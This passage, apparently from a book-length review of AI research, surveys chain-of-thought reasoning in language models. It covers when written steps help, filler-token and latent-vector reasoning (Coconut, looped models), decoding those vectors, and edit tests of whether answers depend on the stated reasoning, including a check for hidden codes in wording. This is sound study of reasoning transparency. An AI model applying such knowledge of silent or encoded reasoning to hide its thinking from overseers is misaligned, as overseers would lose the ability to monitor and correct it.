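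The last prompt tested whether worked examples help only by leading the model to use relevant knowledge. The examples contained the same reasoning, but put it after the answer. The model was only as accurate as when it answered directly. Since the content of the examples hardly changed, the gain in accuracy has to come from the text the model writes before its answer.

### Worked examples with bad reasoning

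The reasoning in the examples can be badly wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The original reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, which leaves 39. The rewritten version subtracts 32 from 42 to find how many more the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem.

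On GSM8K, a version of GPT-3 scored 15 percent without written reasoning, 49 percent with examples of valid reasoning and 40 percent with examples of invalid reasoning. Accuracy fell further, to 23 percent, when Wang and colleagues shuffled the steps, and to 11 percent when the reasoning in each example had nothing to do with its question. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, a follow-up from 2023, reports that invalid examples made hardly any difference to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

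This result applies to the examples, not to the steps the model writes itself. When the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment got the right answer, its own reasoning was nearly always sound, whatever the examples looked like. It had apparently learned to reason this way in its earlier training, and the examples only prompted it to do so. The maze networks trained on swapped traces had no such earlier training.

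### Where written steps help

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. Many researchers had expected it to help with almost any kind of reasoning. A search of 4,642 papers from three conferences found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 percent with a chain of thought and 56.1 percent without.

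The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written reasoning raised scores by as much as 67 points on GSM8K, but brought little or no improvement on questions about common sense, language and reading. Scores also rose on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but up to 95 percent of that gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's response. Because the response counts too, this partly sorts the items by how the model tackled them. The pattern had a few exceptions, such as a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to combine clues about motive, means and opportunity.

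Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why written reasoning helps with mathematics and logic. Suppose Courtney's count of 48 people is 20 percent too high. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. After writing such a plan, the model either gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a computer. Having a plan often accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer usually worked best.

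So written steps seem to help mainly by letting the model carry out operations and keep track of the results. This agrees with the proofs about tracking five objects, though those proofs set no limit on problems as short as most of the school problems. Sprague and colleagues also note that their comparison favors the chain of thought, which uses more computation. A fairer test would give direct answering as much computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

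### Tasks on which thinking in words hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks that language models do worse on when they reason in writing. They chose six tasks that psychologists had found people do worse on when they think in words, and gave the models larger versions of them.

One task uses an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules that generates strings of letters. After seeing some of the strings, people can often tell which new ones fit without being able to state the rules. In a 1993 experiment, people who had to put their thinking into words did worse. Not every study finds this, and some psychologists doubt that such learning is implicit, as *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) notes. Liu and colleagues showed models 15 strings from a grammar and asked whether another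 string belonged with them. GPT-4o was right 88 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64 percent with a chain of thought. Guessing would give 50 percent. Using a chain of thought lowered most other models' scores by two to nine points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58 percent on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94. This last comparison is between two different models, because nobody could switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

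People also recognize a face less well after describing it. Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked them to find the same person among five pictures that all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though one model's drop could have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64 to 51 percent. Words such as "brown hair" fit every candidate, so a description leaves out the details needed to tell them apart.

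In the third task, the model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, learns after each guess whether it was right, and repeats the list until it makes no mistakes. One feature predicts the group 80 percent of the time, while the license plate identifies each vehicle. People who try to explain the groups tend to pursue the imperfect rule and learn more slowly. GPT-4o needed about three passes through the list when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it needed more than 12 on average and typically got stuck at eight correct out of ten. When the prompt firmly told it to match license plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as it had with direct answers. GPT-4o could therefore use the right method in its written reasoning, but didn't do so by default.

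The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks:

| Task | People | Models with a chain of thought | Explanation that Liu and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| spot a contradiction between two statements | worse after explaining how both could be true | mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53 to 94 percent on one dataset | models have seen a great deal of formal logic |
| judge when water in a tilted cup reaches the rim | worse in words than by imagining the movement | no significant change | models have no experience of movement to draw on |
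| choose the best of four apartments from many facts | worse after deliberating | mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81 to 95 percent on the easiest choices | models can reread all the facts |

These explanations came after the results, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might also account for the mismatch. Still, the method found failures efficiently. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and none had an average loss as large as that across these six tasks.

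### Learning a pattern from examples

Learning an artificial grammar is one case of the wider problem of working out a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind, including grids of colored cells, lists of numbers and invented languages. On average, the models scored five percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they wrote a chain of thought, and the gap widened when the prompt contained more examples.

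Part of the trouble is that a chain of thought puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. Moving a model's reasoning in front of the examples improved accuracy, but direct answers were still more accurate. On two datasets, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm too.

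The models were better at applying a rule they had been given than at finding one. On one of the invented languages, they stated the right rules and applied them correctly in only 5 percent of cases, but their chains of thought ended in the right answer in 17 percent. Zheng and colleagues infer that the model also recognizes the pattern in its activations, as it does when it answers directly, and that this sometimes leads to the right answer even when the written reasoning is wrong. That is plausible, but some cases may have a simpler explanation. A set of rules with one mistake still gives the right output whenever the mistake doesn't affect the case at hand.

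Reasoning models had the same problem, using about 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly and doing no better. These models were from early 2025 or before, but 2026 papers also find uneven effects. *BrainBench* (2026) finds that extended thinking helps with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation, but hurts on some trick questions where the first intuition is right. On questions about what other people believe or want, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long deliberation tends to go with wrong answers. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the errors and that harder questions don't fully explain the link.

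Several studies have found that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. According to a review in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), one explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives errors more chances to accumulate. A more capable model can take larger steps safely, so its accuracy peaks with a shorter chain.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

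The best-known argument about the limits of written reasoning began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time, and used a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

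Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the models with thinking did clearly better. On large puzzles, every model failed completely. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also produced shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

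Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, the full solution for 13 disks exceeds the models' 64,000-token limit. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

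In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. The main result held, because the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes only one or two thousand more tokens than a short answer. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen had also noticed these early failures and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, but that doesn't explain the wrong moves, because stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

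A small, steady error rate can cause a sudden collapse in accuracy, even if the model has not reached a limit on reasoning. If a model got each move right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete five disks in 73 percent of attempts and eight disks in only 8 percent. A steady error rate doesn't explain why Claude failed at an earlier move with 12 disks than with ten, or why it could not solve a river puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues think that the river puzzle may be rarer in the training data.

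The two sides were also measuring different abilities. Writing a program shows that a model knows the procedure, while listing 255 moves shows that it can carry it out without error. Sprague and colleagues had also found a year earlier that models were better at writing plans than at executing them.

Later models have made the broad conclusion of Apple's critique hard to defend. Quanta Magazine contrasts the critique with the gold medals that reasoning models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with the solution of the unit distance problem. Neither involves hundreds of mechanical moves, so these successes are weaker evidence about the narrower problem of executing long procedures.

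### What a difference in accuracy can show

When the same model does better with a chain of thought, writing the text must have contributed something. A drop in accuracy is equally good evidence that the text affects the answer. For example, GPT-4o used the reasoning it wrote about vehicles, and this made its results worse. If accuracy stays the same, the text may have had no effect, or it may have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong.

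The condition without reasoning often doesn't fully remove written reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models sometimes ignore an instruction to answer directly. In experiments by Ramji and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still wrote long responses with its reasoning mode off. In Apple's puzzles, the answer was a list of steps, so the models without thinking also wrote out intermediate results.

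Giving both conditions the same number of tokens can change the result. Shojaee and colleagues let the models without thinking use their tokens for several attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. These models did about as well as the thinking models on MATH-500, but worse on newer competition problems and medium-sized puzzles. In practice, several attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is right.

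Even a large gain from written reasoning does not show when the model finds the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, for each step of a response, how likely the model is to succeed if it continues from there. The share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step was 24 percent without thinking and 61 percent with it, and this increase accounted for most of the improvement. Thinking added few responses that started badly and recovered. The paper interprets this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins. But the chance of success at the start would also be high if the model did not yet have the answer and could reliably work it out in writing.

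## Measurements of what models infer with nothing written

Making a model answer immediately is a more direct way to test what it can work out before it writes anything. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) told models to reply with a number and no reasoning. Each prompt contained ten other problems with answers but no reasoning. For models that allow it, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to write the number next.

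Some reasoning models have no setting that turns the reasoning off. In a second study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt forced the start of Gemini 3 Pro's reply and counted every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may lower the model's score. There is also a small chance that the score is too high, because the service that ran the model may sometimes have left out reasoning that took place.

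### How long a problem can be

Well-known mathematics tests are unsuitable for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 percent of the problems on several of them without written reasoning, and its success did not depend on how hard the problems were, which suggests that it remembered the answers. Greenblatt therefore compiled 907 easier contest problems, most of them from an American middle-school competition. On these, Opus 4.5 scored 45 percent when it answered immediately and 91 percent with written reasoning, and it did worse on harder problems, as one would expect.

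In one problem, police handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, and the solver must count the ways to do this. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the one after that has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any steps when the prompt stated the problem five times. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

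Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, converted such results into a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes on problems that a model gets right half the time. The method, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each problem takes a person, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes without written reasoning, and the horizon had doubled every nine months over successive models.

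The human times are the weak point, because Greenblatt had no measurements of people and used Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant. If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes is too high by that factor too, but the doubling time is unaffected. If Opus 4.5 misjudges hard problems more than easy ones, both figures are wrong.

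Horizons have grown somewhat faster when models can write. METR (2026) reports that on its original set of tasks, most of them in software, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of just under five hours on those tasks, with a wide margin of error. The ratio of five hours to 3.5 minutes doesn't measure the value of written reasoning, because programming with tools and contest mathematics are different work. The difference in growth is modest. If both rates continued for five years, the ratio of the horizon with writing to the horizon without it would increase about fourfold.

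### What meaningless tokens can supply

An experimenter can also put meaningless filler text between the question and the answer. In early experiments, replacing the reasoning with dots did not help Google's LaMDA in 2022 or a commercial model that Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman got small transformers to use the dots, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) interprets the 2023 result to mean that models have to be trained to use filler tokens.

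Newer models can use filler text without being trained to do so. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each contest problem in the prompt, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent, far more than chance would explain. Dots, dummy Latin text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

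The effect is larger on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, but only for some models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Problem once, no filler | Then counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
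| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro's drop with counting may be an artifact. In some settings the Gemini models reason much more often despite instructions not to, and those responses are scored as wrong.

Each dot gives the network another place to read the question and store what it computes, without increasing its serial depth. Suppose the question is what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to. Without the dots, the network has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them within the few positions at the end of the prompt. With them, it can retrieve 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them where the answer goes.

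Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler helped two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, only when it came after the question. This is consistent with the network computing at the filler positions, because attention only reaches backward and computation at filler placed before the question cannot use the question. The result is also good evidence against another explanation for the gain, that a prompt announcing extra space for processing might lead the model to treat the question more carefully, as other changes of wording do. That effect should have appeared with the filler in either place.

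They also used a tool called the logit lens, which translates the vectors in each layer into the words they most strongly predict. When DeepSeek V3 gave the sum of two remembered numbers after a row of ten dots, the first number was most visible at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

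To test whether the answer depends on these contents, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and the same question about Haydn, who died at 77. They then copied only the stored vectors for the dots from one run into the other. If the answer depends on these vectors, copying them from the Haydn run into the Mozart run should shift the model from 128 toward 170. With 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and it became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases. The dots therefore carry part of the inference, but in most cases they don't determine the answer alone, since the model still has access to the original question.

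In another task, the model solves a chain of small equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" It has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent, which is surprising because each result depends on the one before. Depth was probably not the limit, though, since four short operations fit easily into 60 layers. With or without dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but with dots they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Dots seem to give the model more room for its usual single pass, and only written steps seem to turn that pass into a step-by-step derivation. Brauer and colleagues point out that this comparison comes from one task and from looking at averaged plots.

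A model can also produce the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71 percent of attempts when prompted not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 percent to 39 percent with dots and 46 percent with counting.

### Questions with two hops

Two-hop questions are a useful test of silent inference because the model has to find a specific intermediate result and then use it. One example is "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The first hop is that Tesla died at 86, and the second is that element 86 is radon.

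A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, because the actress and the country often appear together in its training data. The researchers therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have occurred in the same training text.

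Another way to exclude shortcuts is to train models on made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. The small transformer that Yao and colleagues trained without written steps failed similarly on facts it had never seen combined.

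Part of the difficulty in combining two facts is where in the network each lookup happens. Eden Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to identify the item linking the facts in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones, so a late first lookup can leave no layers for the second. When they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, they corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers they tried this on. In those cases the model had the information it needed, but in a layer too late to use it.

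Greenblatt tested real facts in 2026, with questions built so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5 percent. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model probably treats as another name for Andrew Johnson. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of those with three hops. The newer models did better, especially after filler that counted to 300:

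| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. The scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set that Greenblatt thought contained better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52 percent and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53 percent.

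Without written steps, models answer much more accurately when they can look up the facts in parallel than when one lookup depends on another. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao posted two questions on a prediction site, expecting that future language models would still struggle with them without a chain of thought. The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The second asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 + 6 = 82, and the model must then look up the element with that number, which is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without, and Opus 4.5 never answered correctly. On a larger set of such questions, the extra step lowered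 Opus 4.5's score from 86 to 7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 89 to 36 percent.

Opus 4.5 did far better when it didn't have to remember the facts. Greenblatt gave it tables of all possible answers for each hop, so it only had to find the matching entry and move on to the next table. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. So the network can chain several lookups in one pass. Its errors on ordinary questions seem to come mainly from having to recall facts in the right order through successive layers.

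### Feeding the vector back

All of these models can send a result back to the bottom of the network only as a token. The best-known method for sending back the vector itself is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

Let h_t be the top layer's vector at position t, and e(x) the vector that stands for token x at the bottom of the network. The two modes then differ in a single line:

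- writing: choose a token x using h_t, and make e(x) the next input
- latent mode: make h_t the next input

One special token starts the latent mode and another ends it, after which the model writes its answer as usual. In latent mode the model never has to choose a word. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes committing to one token as a trade-off, since it makes precise computation possible but a wrong early choice can cause later errors.

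Training starts from worked solutions in words. In the first stage, the model learns to write all the steps. In the second, the trainers replace the first step with one or two latent vectors, and the model learns to predict the rest of the text. For 17 × 24, it would have to continue correctly without writing "17 × 20 = 340". Each later stage removes another step, until the model writes only the answer. Training adjusts the vectors only to help predict the text that follows, so they need not encode the deleted step.

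Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Besides the word problems of GSM8K, they used a new test called ProsQA. It has made-up categories linked by statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find out which of two categories something belongs to. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
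| answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| latent vectors from the start, without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, the vectors recover about two thirds of the accuracy gain from written steps while using 8 tokens instead of 25. Pause tokens in the same places help much less.

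Hao and colleagues put more emphasis on ProsQA, where Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points. They suggest that the vectors let the model explore several paths through the categories in parallel. To check this, they made the model switch to words after one latent vector and measured the probability it gave each possible next category. In one case the most probable was "lempus", at 0.33, with the rest spread over other categories. After a second vector, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. A model that writes its steps would probably have chosen "lempus" and got stuck.

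But their own table makes this explanation doubtful. A model that went through the same stages with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5 percent on ProsQA, so almost all of the advantage came from the training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, confirmed this by cutting the latent phase short. The models rarely needed any of their six vectors to reach the same answer on ProsQA. They also used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, after latent vectors or after written steps. Coconut then did no better with its vectors than without them. The models may still search through the categories, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe note, but they could do so while reading the question.

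Coconut's dependence on written solutions is a more serious weakness. Without the training stages that use them, the model did slightly worse on GSM8K than one trained on answers alone. Training is also slow because each vector depends on the one before it, so the network can't process them all in parallel. Coconut didn't do well on a larger model either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 on GSM8K-style problems, and it scored 59 percent with written steps, 30 percent without any and 36 percent with Coconut. An earlier paper had reported 45 percent for Coconut. A related method called CODI, which trains the latent model to match the activations of one that writes its steps, reached 56 percent.

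### Running the same layers again

The second design adds depth at every token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights in three parts. A first group of layers P turns the text x into vectors, a middle block R runs as often as one likes, and a last group C produces the probabilities p for the next token:

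e = P(x)
s₀ = random numbers
s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

The block receives the text's vectors e in every loop, so the state s can't drift away from the question. The number of loops r varied randomly during training, so the model learned to work with few or many. With 32 loops, the network is as deep as an ordinary one with 132 layers. Unlike Coconut, the model learned from ordinary text and needed no worked solutions to train its loops.

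On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, the finished model scored 35 percent with one loop and 70 percent with many. On GSM8K, its score rose from zero to between 35 and 42 percent, depending on how strict the grading was. But the GSM8K prompts contained worked solutions, so the model was also writing steps. That result shows that loops and written steps work together, but leaves open whether loops could replace written steps. The science questions are better evidence of silent inference, because the model only had to choose an option.

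The model also benefited from more loops when the prompt contained more examples. On a harder set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and 32 with 25 or more examples.

Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train their looped model. In the first, the network ended up with the same vector for every token. In the second, the network made no use of the looped state, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third worked after they changed how the layers rescale their vectors and lowered the learning rate. The finished model was about as good as an open model with seven billion weights from the first OLMo series, and well behind later ones, although training it took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. The training data and schedule were not ideal, so its performance is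 a poor guide to how good the design can get.

Loops raise the limit on depth but do not remove it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the limit with a story in which Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. In a similar experiment, a smaller model worked out the right kind of bank only in its deeper layers, so its lower layers could not use the result when processing later words. Looping gives the network more layers in which to work this out. But if the situation keeps changing as the text goes on, each new state depends on the last and has to be computed in a higher layer, until the network runs out of loops. Feeding a vector back into the bottom layer at the next position, as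 Coconut does, avoids this.

### Reading the vectors

Coconut's vectors come from the same place in the model as the vectors that normally produce words, so researchers can check which words they would have produced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for Coconut and CODI, using versions of each built on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. In one of their problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A written solution would calculate 30 minutes for the crosswords, then 40 for the sudokus, then 70 in total. In Coconut, 30 was among the ten most likely tokens for an early vector, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last.

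They wrote a program that looks for such traces. It works back from the answer, checking that each number in a known correct solution appears before the result that depends on it. The program found a complete solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems the models answered correctly, and in 24 to 36 percent of those they got wrong. It found solutions to other problems only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so it wasn't finding patterns everywhere.

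The range of 65 to 93 percent depends on a rule that makes the test easier to pass by letting the program take numbers straight from the question. If 10 and 3 also have to appear in the vectors, the rate falls from 93 to 65 percent for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 65–71 percent to 8–17 percent for the other three models. Those three mostly store results, not the numbers used to compute them, which seems reasonable because the question is still available to them.

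A second program works without the solution. It picks a calculation that a vector might represent, changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes accordingly. For example, if Carmen took 12 minutes per crossword, the vector that represented 30 should now represent 36. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed a full chain of steps for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three checks, and for 67 percent when each had to pass all three. The checks show that the vectors depend on the question, but showing that the answer depends on the vectors would require a transplant like the one Brauer and colleagues carried out with dots.

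Brauer and colleagues also decoded the dots without knowing the solution. They gave another language model the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions and asked it to guess what the first model was thinking about. Its best two guesses included the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of correct answers. The second model inferred some of these values from the names of elements and similar clues. When the list contained only the numbers, its accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82 to 36 percent for questions that add two facts.

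It seems clearer to call inference of this kind implicit, even though a reader with access to the activations can partly recover it. The 30 and 40 in Coconut's vectors have their ordinary meaning, and the model needs at least some of its vectors for arithmetic. But nothing is written, and the network does the same thing whether or not anyone decodes its vectors. If decoding made inference explicit, an old model's inference would become explicit whenever somebody invented a better decoder. The invented tokens that Ramji and colleagues trained are close to the reverse case, since they are visible on the page but nobody can understand them.

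The recovery may also depend on how the models learned. Coconut and CODI train on worked solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that this is why the models' vectors resemble written steps. They expect less success with models that learn latent reasoning from ordinary text, as the looped model of Geiping and colleagues does. Geiping and colleagues plotted their model's state from loop to loop for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and it circled in a regular orbit instead of settling on a value. They think the orbits may help with arithmetic, as similar periodic patterns do in ordinary transformers, but an orbit doesn't correspond to any word or number that a reader could write in a chain of thought.

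## Tests that edit the written reasoning

Experimenters test whether an answer depends on a particular step in a chain of thought by changing that step and checking whether the answer changes. Switching off the whole chain can't show this, because it removes every step at once.

Suppose a model adds 26 + 37 + 48 by writing "26 + 37 = 63" and then "63 + 48 = 111". An experimenter changes the first 63 to 73 and deletes everything after it, so that the model can't copy 111 from the second line. The experimenter then either makes the model answer at once or lets it keep writing. If the model answers 121, it used the 73, and if it answers 111, it didn't. When a model that kept writing answers 111, its text may show why. It may have written "wait, 26 + 37 is 63", or continued with 63 without mentioning the 73.

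On longer problems, the result depends on whether the model must answer immediately or can keep writing. A model that must answer immediately has little chance to repair an error in the edited reasoning, but it also can't benefit from a step that would have helped only later in the reasoning.

### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of edit to the chains of thought that a model with 175 billion weights wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains were short, averaging about four sentences.

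In one test, researchers cut off the written reasoning after a given sentence and asked the model for its answer. When they removed all the reasoning, the answer changed less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

Another test inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue. In one question, 30 percent of a people called the Huhulians own a TV and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of all Huhulians own at least four. When the written reasoning had 20 percent instead of 24, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

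The table shows the model's accuracy and how often these two edits changed its answer, averaged over all the places in the text where Lanham and colleagues made them.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
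| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Answers can depend on the written reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but editing it changed more answers than on any other dataset except AQuA. The reasoning must have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

The other two edits tested particular explanations of why written reasoning helps. Rows of dots, which supply only extra computation, did not help this model. (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same edit to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, replacing the whole chain with three dots and checking whether the answer changes.) Lanham and colleagues also had the reasoning reworded by a model that could not see the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which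 is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words or punctuation.

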